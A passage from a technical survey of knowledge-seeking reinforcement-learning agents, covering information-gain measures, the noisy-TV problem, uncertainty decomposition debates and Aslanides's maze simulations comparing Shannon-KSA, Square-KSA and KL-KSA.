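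The prior makes a large difference at the beginning. If each of the 256 counts starts at 1/256 instead of 1, the agent suspects that one shade will dominate but doesn't know which. The same formula then makes the first look worth 4.55 nats, nearly eleven times as much. Sun and colleagues use priors of this kind to show that an agent's expected total gain can be infinite even if it multiplies a gain t steps ahead by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. They imagine slot machines with ever more possible outcomes. The first pull of a machine with n outcomes is worth about ln n, and if new machines become available fast enough, the gains grow faster than the discount shrinks them.

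When the random source is a whole screen, how long it holds the agent depends on whether the agent assumes that all pixels follow the same distribution. Suppose the screen has a million pixels and shows 30 frames per second, and the agent always picks the larger immediate gain. It can either watch the next frame or visit an unexplored cell that yields 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. If the agent assumes a shared distribution, each frame gives it a million samples from the same source. The kth frame then yields about 127.5/k nats, so the agent leaves for the cell after about 184 frames, or six seconds. If it assumes that every pixel has its own unrelated distribution, each frame gives it only one sample from each of a million sources, and it leaves after about 184 million frames, or 71 days. The gain tends to zero under both assumptions, but an agent that makes the second one would look very much like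 an agent stuck on noise.

### Countable classes and a limit on the total

The agent's total information gain from the coin has no limit because the agent can always narrow down the bias further. The total is limited if the model class is countable (its hypotheses can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and the prior has finite entropy.

KL-KSA's utility at each step is the fall in the entropy of its beliefs. These falls add up to the entropy of the prior, Ent(w), minus the entropy of the latest beliefs, because the intermediate entropies cancel. Entropy over a countable class is never negative, so the total cannot exceed Ent(w), whatever the agent does or perceives. The divergences from prior to posterior have the same expected total under the mixture, so the limit holds for them on average. For the stuck-or-static pixel with equal weights, the limit is 1 bit, and the agent expects to gain 0.31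 bits of that from the first look.

For example, an agent might consider only 101 biases for the coin: 0%, 1%, 2%, ..., 100%. If it gives them equal weights at the start, it can gain at most ln 101 ≈ 4.62 nats, however many times it tosses the coin. The agent with the continuous prior expects to gain more than that after about 24,000 tosses. Making the grid ten times finer raises the limit by only 2.3 nats.

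Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, reach the same limit by way of prediction. Their learner only predicts and does not act, but the argument also works for an agent with a fixed policy. Let μ be the true environment, and suppose it is in the model class. At each step, KL(μ‖ξ) measures how far the mixture's prediction is from the true probabilities. Added up over time, these divergences have the same average as

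ln [μ(history) / ξ(history)],

where μ(history) and ξ(history) are the probabilities that μ and ξ give to everything observed so far. The mixture contains μ with weight w(μ), so ξ(history) is at least w(μ) × μ(history). The ratio is therefore at most 1/w(μ), and the expected total divergence is at most −ln w(μ), even over an infinite future. This is a version of a classic result by Ray Solomonoff. If the true environment has a prior weight of 1/1,000, the total is at most 6.9 nats on average. Averaging −ln w(ν) over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior, gives Ent(w) again.

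However, the agent decides whether to keep watching by forecasting the gain, using beliefs that may be badly wrong. Along the history that the true environment μ produces, these forecasts can add up to more than Ent(w). Lattimore and colleagues prove that their total is at most Ent(w)/w(μ) on average, because any event with probability p under μ has probability at least w(μ) × p under the mixture. Since this bound is finite, the forecasts tend to zero with probability 1.

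Lattimore and colleagues prove a much better bound for K equally likely hypotheses, 6 ln² K + 14 ln K + 8. For 1,000 hypotheses this is 391 nats instead of 6,908, so a forecast of more than 0.01 nats can occur at most 39,100 times on average. The bound cannot improve very much, because they also construct classes in which the forecasts total more than ½ ln² K − 1. For 1,000 hypotheses that is about 23 nats, although the prior entropy is only 6.9 nats.

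These are all averages, and an unlucky agent can do worse. Suppose the stuck-or-static pixel is static but shows white ten times in a row, a 1 in 1,024 chance. The agent then gives "static" a weight of only 1/1,025. Its prediction diverges from the truth by 3.12 nats, but it expects to gain just 0.0035 nats from another look, so it would leave for almost anything else. Low expected gain therefore doesn't prove that the agent has understood the source. Lattimore and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true divergence never exceeds the agent's expected gain divided by (w(μ) × δ). But for a prior weight w(μ) of 1/1,000 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that limit is 20,000 times the expected gain.

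### Priors over every computable environment

The most ambitious model class contains every computable environment. The usual prior gives each environment ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. This prior has infinite entropy.

The universal prior's entropy is infinite even if we count only the environments that show n white pixels and then only black ones, for n = 2, 3, 4, and so on. Up to a constant factor, the universal prior gives every hypothesis at least as much weight as any computable prior does. Weights proportional to 1/(n ln² n) have a finite sum and are easy to compute, so the universal prior must give the environment with n white pixels at least a constant times 1/(n ln² n). That environment then adds at least roughly a constant times 1/(n ln n) to the entropy, and these contributions sum to infinity.

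An agent with this prior has no finite limit on what it could expect to learn over an infinite life, but the bound on prediction still holds. If the shortest program for the true environment is 1,000 bits long, the total divergence is at most about 693 nats on average. If there are finitely many possible percepts, the expected gain from the next one also tends to zero, because almost all of the posterior ends up on hypotheses that make the same prediction about it.

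In practice, the agent cannot rank two plans that both have infinite value. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives two remedies. Discounting works for both entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents. A prior with finite entropy works only for the information-seeking agent, because a permanent source of noise gives the entropy-seeking agent infinite total value under any prior.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, choose the second remedy by making the prior proportional to 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)) for some small ε > 0. This prior gives long programs little enough weight to make its entropy finite, and it keeps every computable environment in the class.

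### What the theorems cover

The main theorems about these agents concern strong asymptotic optimality. An agent has this property in a class of environments if, in each of them, the value of its policy converges to the best possible value with probability 1. For a knowledge-seeking agent, value means its own utility, so optimality alone does not prevent it from seeking noise, and an agent that was optimal at collecting entropy would be very good at finding it.

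Orseau proved that his 2011 agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for certain ways of choosing how far ahead it plans. The result concerns deterministic environments, where entropy and information gain coincide.

Leike and Hutter state the corresponding KL-KSA theorem for deterministic computable environments, while other summaries include stochastic ones too. These statements are compatible, because a theorem about stochastic environments also covers deterministic ones. Leike and Hutter describe Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA in the same sentence, and may have named the class that suits both. The wider reading also fits better with the abstract in which Orseau and colleagues describe KL-KSA as an optimal agent that works for any countable class of stochastic environments and any prior.

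A Bayesian agent with a universal prior eventually predicts the results of its own actions correctly, but it can stay wrong forever about actions it never takes. Orseau and colleagues also showed that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of the actions it does not take. Roughly, if the agent were still unsure what an available action would do, it would expect to gain information by trying it. An agent that watched a screen forever could not learn this much about the rest of its world, so KL-KSA cannot keep watching forever if the theorem's assumptions are met. The theorem does not limit how long the agent takes to leave, so the 71-day stay is consistent with it.

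Even then, KL-KSA's beliefs need not settle on a single hypothesis. Two environments may behave identically until some distant time, and no earlier observation can distinguish them.

### Computing an approximation

When the class contains every computable environment, no program can run these agents exactly, but successive guesses can approach a nearly optimal policy. For an exactly optimal policy, Leike and Hutter's proof also requires a hypothetical oracle that decides whether any given program will ever halt. This is because when two actions tie or nearly tie in value, ever better estimates may never settle which is higher. A nearly optimal agent can pick either.

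Their class includes programs that stop producing percepts, so the mixture's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. This is why the entropy-seeking agent preferred the uninformative β in the example with actions α and β. Solomonoff's normalisation fixes this by scaling the probabilities up until they add to 1. Action α then gives each of two percepts a probability of 1/2, for an entropy of 1 bit, while β gives its only percept a probability of 1, for an entropy of zero, so the agent now prefers α.

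Leike and Hutter show that normalising does not reduce computability. It overstates the value of α, whose true expected gain is only 0.1 bits, but the resulting ranking is correct.

### BayesExp and Inq

A limit on total gain also helps an agent that seeks ordinary reward decide when to stop exploring. BayesExp, which Lattimore defined in *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, starts each burst of exploration when the expected gain exceeds the shrinking threshold ε. It then follows the best information-seeking policy for one "effective horizon", the number of steps that contain all but a fraction ε of the total discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and ε = 0.01, this is 459 steps.

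If the total gain cannot exceed B, the agent can start at most about B/ε bursts of exploration, on average, before the threshold drops below ε. Multiplying this number by the length of a burst gives an upper bound on the steps it spends exploring. If the threshold falls slowly enough, the fraction of steps spent exploring goes to zero.

Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments, meaning that its average shortfall in reward over its life so far tends to zero. The agent may still do badly during rare bursts. Leike and Hutter built a variant that has the same property and that a program can approach through successive guesses. They expect this is impossible for BayesExp itself, but have not proved it.

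Cohen and colleagues wanted the shortfall itself to tend to zero, not just its average. No deterministic policy can achieve this in every computable environment, so their agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), explores at random. It considers "expeditions" of every length m, which are the m-step plans with the highest expected information gain. At each step, the probability of taking the next action of a given expedition is the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and η times the expedition's expected gain, where η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1, and the second reduces exploration as the agent runs out of things to learn.

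Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments, provided that it does not plan further and further ahead over time. Because Inq's prior has finite entropy, the expected information gain from every expedition tends to zero, and so does the total probability of exploring. Replacing information gain with predictive entropy would not work. With η = 1, a single fair coin within reach would permanently keep the probability of a one-step expedition at its maximum of 1/2, because every toss has an entropy of 0.693 nats.

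Inq is not meant to be fast. At every step, it decides at random whether to continue an expedition. For a three-step expedition, the probability of continuing is at most 1/36 per step, so the chance of deliberately completing one is at most 1 in 46,656.

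## Assumptions on which the zero depends

KL-KSA expects to gain no information from a die it knows to be fair. Its hypotheses are fixed rules for predicting percepts, and every rule it still considers possible gives each face a probability of 1/6. This result depends on what the agent's beliefs are about, whether its model class contains the true environment, and whether it has enough computing power to apply Bayes' rule.

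### A die that yields ln 6 nats on every throw

Many agents hold beliefs about the current state of the world as well as about its laws. A robot may know how doors work but not whether a particular door is open. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, measures information gain about the state by the usual divergence from prior to posterior. If the state includes the face that a fair die shows, each throw takes the agent from six equally likely faces to certainty about one, a gain of ln 6 ≈ 1.79 nats. The gain doesn't shrink with repeated throws, because each new face is unknown beforehand.

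Just before this example, Belikov writes that a source of noise should produce a high prediction error but little information gain. That is also correct, but it applies to a model whose hidden state does not include the roll.

The entropy of the prior, which limited the total gain in the previous section, does not prevent noise-seeking here because it limits only what an agent can learn about something that stays the same. An agent searching six drawers for keys can gain at most ln 6 nats, because the keys do not move. A thousand throws of a die have 6¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outcomes, so an agent observing them can gain 1,000 × ln 6 nats. If each sequence of throws is a separate hypothesis, all the hypotheses are also deterministic, as they were for Orseau's 2011 agent in front of the random screen.

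The two kinds of gain add up:

gain about laws and state together = gain about the laws + gain about the state, given the laws.

For the known die, these terms are 0 and ln 6. Whenever the percept fully reveals the state, the last term, the gain about the state, equals the average entropy of the hypotheses, which is the noise that KL-KSA subtracts. Including this term adds the noise back, and the sum is predictive entropy, which is Shannon-KSA's average utility.

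The information gain therefore depends on where the designer's model places the randomness. Suppose a camera delivers static, and two models predict the same images with the same probabilities. In one, the screen changes at random and the camera sees it perfectly, so each frame's full entropy counts as gain about the state. The gain is zero in the other model, where the screen is blank and the static comes from a faulty camera.

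Even a permanent information gain does not draw an agent to noise if the gain is the same for every action. In a linear-Gaussian model, often used for tracking moving objects, the agent's uncertainty about the hidden quantity is a normal distribution with variance P, and the sensor adds normal noise with variance R. One observation gains ½ ln(1 + P/R) nats. If P = R, the gain is 0.35 nats, and it stays there if the object's random motion keeps restoring the uncertainty. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) points out that with constant sensor noise this term never varies, so it cannot influence the agent. The agent explores only if it can move to places where the sensor noise is higher or lower. Where R is a third of P, an observation gains 0.69 nats. Such an agent prefers random motion that it can see clearly to noise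 in its own sensor.

Belikov calls the general problem "camping on a toy" and thinks that changing the agent probably can't solve it. He proposes environments in which energy runs out, so that an agent has to leave its toy to find food. His doubt about changing the agent is too pessimistic when the measure is information gained about fixed laws, because that gain fades with repeated rolls of a die, but it seems right when the measure is information gained about a state that keeps changing at random.

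### States and parameters in active inference

Active inference, a theory of perception and action from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, includes both kinds of gain. An agent scores a plan by how well the expected outcomes match its preferences and by how much information it expects to receive. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) separates a "state term", the information that an observation carries about the hidden state, from "novelty", the information that an outcome carries about the model's parameters, here the probabilities of moving between states. When observations reveal the state, the state term one step ahead equals the expected noise plus novelty. Novelty falls roughly as one over the number of visits, while the state term converges to the entropy of the true transitions, which is zero only if the transitions are deterministic.

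For a die with unknown probabilities and a uniform prior, the state term on the first throw is 1.79 nats, of which 0.34 is novelty. After 600 throws in which every face has come up equally often, the state term is still 1.79 nats, but novelty has fallen to 0.004. The standard agent adds a separate novelty term to the state term, which already includes novelty, so it counts novelty twice and the noise once.

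This can make the agent give up a lot of reward. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 and always leads to the same state, while another gives a reward of 0.5 and rolls a fair six-sided die whose odds the agent knows. If the agent values a nat as much as a unit of reward, the first button scores 1 and the second scores 0.5 + 1.79 = 2.29. An agent that picks the higher score rolls the die every time, losing half a unit of reward per step. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that in some environments the state term causes a loss that grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even if the agent already knows all the transition probabilities and rewards.

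Using only novelty removes this attraction, but an agent that also wants reward may stop exploring too soon. After n visits, the error in an estimated value is typically of order 1/√n, while novelty is of order 1/n. Kandemir and Çelikok construct an environment with four states and two actions in which a greedy agent that gives novelty a fixed weight has at least a 1 in 24 chance of permanently abandoning the best action. Their fix uses the square root of novelty, scaled by the range of possible values. This also tends to zero on a known die, but more slowly. For example, a novelty of 0.004 has a square root of about 0.06.

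An agent can also keep gaining information about parameters for its whole life. Kandemir and Çelikok show that an agent learning which observations each state produces can prefer a worse action merely because that action leads to many distinct observations. If the agent lives for 1,000 episodes, 2,002 underlying states are enough to make the loss proportional to the number of episodes. The cause is too many unknown parameters, as it was for the unfamiliar screen that held an ideal agent for 71 days.

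Active inference does not require a designer to include the state term. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) separated the theory's methods of inference and action selection from its objective, and found that other intrinsic motivations, including knowledge seeking, could replace that objective. Designers of neural-network agents that compute curiosity from a learned hidden state must also choose whether to include the state term.

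### When no hypothesis is true

The convergence theorems in the previous section assume that the true environment is in the model class. When it is not, an agent can get stuck on noise, as Orseau's 2011 agent does at the random screen, which none of its deterministic hypotheses describes.

A less serious error in the agent's hypotheses has a smaller effect. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 3/4 of the time or 1/4 of the time, and starts with even odds between them. Each head triples the odds in favour of the first hypothesis and each tail divides them by three, so the agent's beliefs depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. Because the coin is fair, this difference is a random walk that keeps returning to zero. Each time it does, the agent is back at even odds and expects to gain 0.19 bits from the next toss.

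The returns become rarer, but the agent's forecast gains still add up to about 0.56√n bits over n tosses. That is 56 bits after 10,000 tosses, although its prior had only 1 bit of entropy. If the class also contained the fair coin, and all three hypotheses started with equal weight, the average total would be at most 4.75 bits, by the limit Ent(w)/w(μ) from the previous section.

Individual forecasts are also wrong. When heads lead by two, the agent is 90% sure that the coin is mostly heads, and it expects the next toss to reduce the entropy of its beliefs by 0.07 bits, but a toss of the fair coin raises that entropy by 0.05 bits on average. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) describes this gap in general terms. The true expected gain averages over data from the world, but an agent has to use data simulated from its own model, and the resulting error depends on how much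 the model differs from the world.

Still, an agent that had something else to do would leave this coin. Once the lead reaches four in either direction, which takes a fair coin only 16 tosses on average, the expected gain is below 0.01 bits. The agent then leaves, 99% sure of something false. Its beliefs about the coin don't change while it is away, so it has no reason to come back.

An agent can also have the right kind of model but underestimate the noise. Suppose it estimates a fixed quantity from readings that it believes have a standard deviation of 1 but that actually have one of 10. After n readings, it expects to gain about 1/(2n) nats from the next one, but its beliefs move by about 50/n nats on average, measured by divergence, a hundred times as much as expected. An agent that plans with its forecasts would leave at the usual time, while one that learns from realised gains would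 stay about a hundred times as long.

The problem also arises in robotics, where engineers use expected information gain to choose movements that reveal physical properties such as mass or friction. *Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that leaving some unknown parameters out of the calculation distorts the measure and can make a robot seek spurious information. For example, a four-legged robot that slips on ice may find it hard to tell whether the ground or a worn motor caused the slip. The paper's method selects the parameters that the data can identify and reduces the influence of the rest. In navigation and manipulation tasks, selecting parameters improved performance by 35%, and reducing the influence of the others improved it by 22%. The tasks involved omitted causes rather than pure noise, so the results support the general warning more than they show a robot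 seeking unlearnable noise.

An agent can't tell from its current beliefs that all its hypotheses are wrong. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) therefore supplements the usual terms for noise and disagreement with a bias term that compares the model with an external standard. For a curious agent, the simplest precaution is to include enough noisy hypotheses in the model class. An agent that allowed any probability of heads for the coin would settle on 1/2, and its expected information gain would fall toward zero as before.

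### A seed too long to search

A pseudo-random generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. Computers usually produce random numbers this way, so most simulated noisy TVs are pseudo-random. Suppose a generator with a 256-bit seed fills a screen with a million black and white pixels. An ideal agent that knows the program has 2²⁵⁶ equally likely hypotheses, one per seed, all of them deterministic. It can gain at most 256 bits, nearly all from the first few hundred pixels. After that it can predict every pixel, so even Shannon-KSA gets no further reward from watching.

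No real agent could try all the seeds, because that would mean running the generator about 10⁷⁷ times. Cryptographers call a generator secure if no program that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length) can distinguish its output from true randomness with more than negligible success. Whether such generators exist depends on the conjecture that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

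In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measure information for observers with limited computing time. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within the time limit, they choose the one that minimises the program's length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data using its predictions. The program's length is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that such an observer can extract. The remaining bits are the "time-bounded entropy", which is noise to that observer.

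Finzi and colleagues prove that the n-bit output of a secure generator has time-bounded entropy between n − 2 − nε and n + c bits, and epiplexity of at most c + nε. The term c is a constant, and ε is the negligible advantage that a polynomial-time program might have in distinguishing the output from random bits. For the bounded observer, the million pixels therefore contain about a million bits of noise and almost no structure, although their Shannon entropy is only 256 bits. Truly random pixels would have nearly the same time-bounded entropy and epiplexity.

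How a bounded agent behaves in front of this screen depends on its hypotheses as well as its measure. If its model class includes "each pixel is black or white with probability 1/2", it soon puts nearly all its weight on that hypothesis and expects almost no further gain, as with true static. But an agent might instead keep every possible seed in its class without being able to check any of them against the pixels. It would still count 256 bits left to learn, so it could go on expecting up to a bit from every pixel and seeking information that exists but that it cannot extract.

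*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* would avoid this mistake by defining the reduction in uncertainty through the agent's actual learning procedure. If the procedure never identifies the seed, none of the uncertainty about the pixels counts as reducible. It is also risky to use "epistemic" and "reducible" as synonyms, because uncertainty about the seed comes from ignorance of a fixed fact, yet more data will not reduce it for a bounded agent. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) credits Baan and colleagues with observing that an uncertainty's source is separate from whether it can be reduced.

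A measure based on epiplexity would be almost zero for such a screen. One simple estimate of epiplexity is the area between a neural network's prediction loss curve during training and its final loss. On pseudo-random pixels, the loss soon settles at 1 bit per pixel, so the area is close to zero. On data with a pattern that the network can learn, the loss falls and the area is larger. This estimate resembles Schmidhuber's reward for improvement, summed over training. However, Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity for choosing training data, not for rewarding agents, and they stress that it does not measure whether the structure is useful for any particular task.

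### The dispute over mutual information

Machine learning researchers also use expected information gain, usually called mutual information, to report how uncertain a model is. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls the measure "conceptually pleasing" because it equals how much knowing the model's parameters would reduce uncertainty about a label. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) that mutual information does not measure ignorance.

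Their main example is a coin of unknown bias. With a uniform belief about the bias, a common way to represent complete ignorance, mutual information is 0.28 bits (the 0.193 nats of the previous section) and the estimated noise is 0.72 bits. If the agent instead knows that the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and considers both equally likely, mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit. The agent surely knows more in the second case, but its measured model uncertainty is higher. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, not lack of knowledge.

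They also object that the measure changes when beliefs shift along the scale, even if their spread stays the same. A coin whose bias is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6 gives 0.03 bits, while one whose bias is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1 gives 0.11 bits. This difference makes sense for an agent choosing what to observe, because a single tail rules out a bias of 1, whereas no single toss can rule out 0.4 or 0.6.

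Mutual information rises when beliefs spread out around the same average. The spread leaves the mixture's prediction unchanged, so predictive entropy stays the same, while the average entropy of the hypotheses falls because entropy is a concave function. The complaint that mutual information can fail to rise in this case is therefore mistaken. The example that Wimmer and colleagues give moves from biases of 0.45 and 0.95 to a uniform belief, which changes the average from 0.7 to 0.5, so it is not a spread around the same average. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the complaint.

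No measure can both peak at the uniform belief and always rise when beliefs spread out around the same average. Replacing each bias θ in a uniform belief with "always heads" with probability θ and "always tails" otherwise keeps the average at 1/2 but spreads the beliefs out, and the result is the two-sided belief from the main example. A measure that rises with spread must therefore be higher for the two-sided belief than for the uniform one. Variance is also higher, at 1/4 compared with 1/12, although *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* adopts a variance-based measure on the grounds that it avoids the violations. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) compares three measures of model uncertainty, and none of them peaks at the uniform belief.

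*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) notes that variance can also miss disagreements between hypotheses, whereas mutual information responds to the whole shape of each hypothesis's prediction. Suppose one hypothesis predicts a reading of exactly 0, and another predicts −1 or 1 with equal probability. Both means are 0, so the variance between them is zero, but a single reading would show which hypothesis is true and yield 1 bit.

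The disagreement is partly about what the score is for. Wimmer and colleagues accept that the mathematics is correct, but note that the score was originally used in active learning to choose data that reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses. For that purpose, the coin that is either always heads or always tails should score higher than the coin with the uniform prior, because one toss reveals which it is. But the score covers only the next observation. A hundred tosses of the coin with the uniform prior yield an expected 2.7 bits, while the other coin can never yield more than 1. An agent that used the score to measure everything left to learn would therefore rank the two coins in the wrong order.

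*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* takes a similar position and tests it. In simple models that allowed exact Bayesian updating and were certain to converge to the truth, expected information gain (mutual information) was often a poor estimate of how far predictive entropy would fall in the long run. It was a better estimate of how much the next observation would add to knowledge of the parameters. In the active learning experiments, choosing data by expected information gain led to better predictions than choosing by predictive entropy, even though predictive entropy tended to be the better estimate of the long-run fall. These results support using expected information gain to choose the next observation, but they also support much of the criticism of it as a general measure of ignorance.

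The criticism of the noise estimate is harder to answer, because that estimate, the average entropy of the hypotheses' predictions, changes with what the agent knows. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. The true noise was the same throughout, but in three of four cases the estimate started high and fell as the data increased. When they reduced the images to as few as 3 × 3 pixels, the estimated noise rose, but model uncertainty generally stayed very low even when accuracy collapsed.

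A uniform belief is also the same whether an agent knows nothing about a coin or knows that it came from a factory that makes coins of every bias equally often. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that ordinary probabilities may be the wrong tool for representing ignorance. KL-KSA would assign the first toss the same value in both cases, and an agent that looks only for differences between its hypotheses has no obvious reason to value the tosses differently.

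Estimating the measure from a few models adds another error. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) studies ensembles, groups of separately trained networks whose predictions stand in for the hypotheses. Suppose the average prediction gives one of two classes a probability of 2%. With fifty networks, one could give that class 100% and the rest 0%, which would make all 0.14 bits of entropy model uncertainty. With five networks, disagreement at that average is greatest when four give the class 0% and one gives it 10%, so the calculation assigns 0.09 bits to noise and only 0.05 to model uncertainty.

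This restriction applies when the estimated noise is below (log 2)/N for N networks, so it applies in fewer cases when the ensemble is larger. In the experiments of Christensen and colleagues, the share of uncertainty that counted as model uncertainty rose with the number of networks in the ensemble. It fell to about 20% when the individual networks were largest, because larger networks make more confident predictions. An agent with this problem would overlook things it could learn. Real noise makes the estimates unreliable in a different way. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* cites a 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators of model uncertainty do little better than chance once the data contain a non-trivial amount of noise.

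## Simulations with exact or nearly exact Bayesian agents

Algebra can show which agent prefers noise when it chooses a single percept, but over hundreds of steps an agent's behaviour also depends on how well it plans and what else it can discover nearby. Simulations can test this in worlds small enough for a computer to apply Bayes' rule exactly or nearly exactly. Aslanides ran the first such comparison of Shannon-KSA, Square-KSA and KL-KSA, using software he wrote for the purpose.

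### A maze with one dispenser

The agents move through a maze on a 10 × 10 grid of tiles. Most tiles are empty or walls, and one is a dispenser, which gives a reward with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends on it. The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is. Its percept consists of the reward and four bits, which indicate whether each neighbouring tile is a wall. An empty tile looks the same as the dispenser, so the agent has to step on a tile to test it, and a single step without a reward does not rule out the dispenser. The dispenser's reward is the only source of randomness in the maze, and the knowledge-seeking agents treat it as just part of the percept.

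Aslanides ran each agent 50 times for 200 steps, always in the same maze, and recorded the share of reachable tiles it visited. Before every action, the agent used its own model to simulate 600 possible futures, each six steps long, and updated its simulated beliefs along the way. It used this method, Monte Carlo tree search, because calculating the best plan exactly would take far too long.

### A noise source beside the starting tile

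In an experiment called "hooked on noise", Aslanides put a noise source next to the agents' starting tile. The source emitted random symbols from an alphabet so large that each symbol was less probable than anything the agents expected to find by exploring. Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA stopped exploring and watched the source constantly, while KL-KSA ignored it and explored the maze as usual.

Aslanides designed this environment to trap two of the three agents, so the result already followed from the algebra. The experiment confirms that the result also holds with an approximate planner, but it can't show how often an entropy-seeking agent would get stuck in an environment that wasn't designed to trap it. It also doesn't show how KL-KSA behaves when it must first learn the noise's probabilities. The agents apparently knew these from the start, since watching the noise never changed KL-KSA's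 beliefs.

### The dispenser as an accidental noise source

The ordinary maze gives better evidence because it contains no deliberate trap. Aslanides ran the agents there with two different models. In the dispenser-location model, the agent knows the layout, the probability of reward and that there is exactly one dispenser, so its hypotheses differ only in where the dispenser is. In the factorised model, the agent has separate beliefs about each tile, so it must also learn where the walls are, how many dispensers there are and how often they give a reward.

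The table gives the average percentage of reachable tiles visited after 200 steps, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Agent | Factorised model | Dispenser-location model |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 98.8 ± 0.93 | 77.2 ± 20.6 |
| Square-KSA | 86.9 ± 7.8 | 66.2 ± 27.4 |
| Shannon-KSA | 72.7 ± 10.0 | 65.9 ± 29.6 |

With the dispenser-location model, the agent has nothing left to learn after a single payout, which rules out every other location. The dispenser is then the only tile whose percepts the agent can't predict. Predictive entropy is 0.81 bits per step there and zero everywhere else. Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA therefore stay on the dispenser, and their average exploration levels off after about 150 steps.

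For KL-KSA, every action is now worth zero. It breaks ties at random, so it wanders through the maze and sometimes reaches a tile it hasn't visited. This explains at least part of its 11-point lead. The lead is also only a little over twice its standard error of about 5 points for 50 runs.

The share of tiles visited is a poor measure of learning with this model. If KL-KSA happens to find the dispenser early, it has nothing left to learn, but the run counts as poor exploration. Such runs are one reason for the large standard deviations.

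With the factorised model, a payout on one tile doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the others, so KL-KSA still has a reason to visit them. After 100 steps, it had explored over 90% of the maze on average. In one run, it first reached the dispenser at step 72, moved on, and had visited every reachable tile long before step 200. Aslanides and colleagues show a longer run in which the agent was still gaining information at step 440 from tiles it had already visited. It could still learn from them because, after v visits to an empty tile, it gives a payout there a probability of 1/(v + 2), which never reaches zero.

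The entropy-seeking agents also explored more with the factorised model, although the dispenser was just as random. An agent assigns a 50% chance of reward to a tile it has seen but not yet stepped on, so the first step there is worth 1 bit to Shannon-KSA, compared with 0.81 bits from a familiar dispenser. The agent may therefore leave the dispenser for an untested tile next to it. If it must first cross several familiar tiles that offer almost no entropy, staying at the dispenser is worth more.

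In a maze with a modest amount of noise, Square-KSA missed 13% of the tiles on average, and KL-KSA missed about 1%. The 12-point difference is similar to the one with the other model, but its standard error is only about 1 point. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that KL-KSA explores better than Square-KSA.

### Why the planner handicaps Shannon-KSA

Shannon-KSA explored 14 points less than Square-KSA with the factorised model. The difference between the two measures does not obviously explain such a large gap. For example, if a percept has only two possible outcomes, both measures are highest at even odds and rank any two such percepts in the same order. Aslanides suspected that the planner caused the gap.

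The tree search scores each action to decide which to simulate next. The score is the action's average value in the simulations so far, scaled by the range of possible utilities, plus a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried. Square-KSA's utility always lies between −1 and 0, and Aslanides takes KL-KSA's to range from zero to the entropy of its uniform prior. Shannon-KSA's utility has no upper limit, so he arbitrarily used 1,000 bits as the limit.

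This choice gives Shannon-KSA's simulated values almost no influence on the search. Six steps on a familiar dispenser are worth about 4.9 bits, which adds only 0.0008 to the score after dividing by 6 × 1,000. If the search has tried four actions 120 times each and a fifth 119 times, the missing try adds 0.0014 to the fifth action's score with the usual weight on the bonus (√2). That is more than the dispenser's whole value. For Square-KSA, the dispenser's scaled advantage over a familiar empty tile is 0.375.

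The search therefore tries all of Shannon-KSA's actions almost equally often, including at later simulated steps. As a result, it evaluates each first action as if the agent would move nearly at random afterwards. This makes it poor at finding plans that need several purposeful moves, such as crossing familiar ground to reach an unexplored corner.

Aslanides also considered the opposite error, setting the limit too low, which would make the agent chase very improbable percepts. But 1,000 bits looks far too high for this maze, because even after 200 visits to an empty tile, a payout there would be worth only 7.7 bits. The gap between Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA is therefore probably at least partly an artefact of the planner, and runs with other limits would show how much of it is. The dispenser-location results can't show this, because variation between runs could easily hide a difference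 of several points.

### Other approximations

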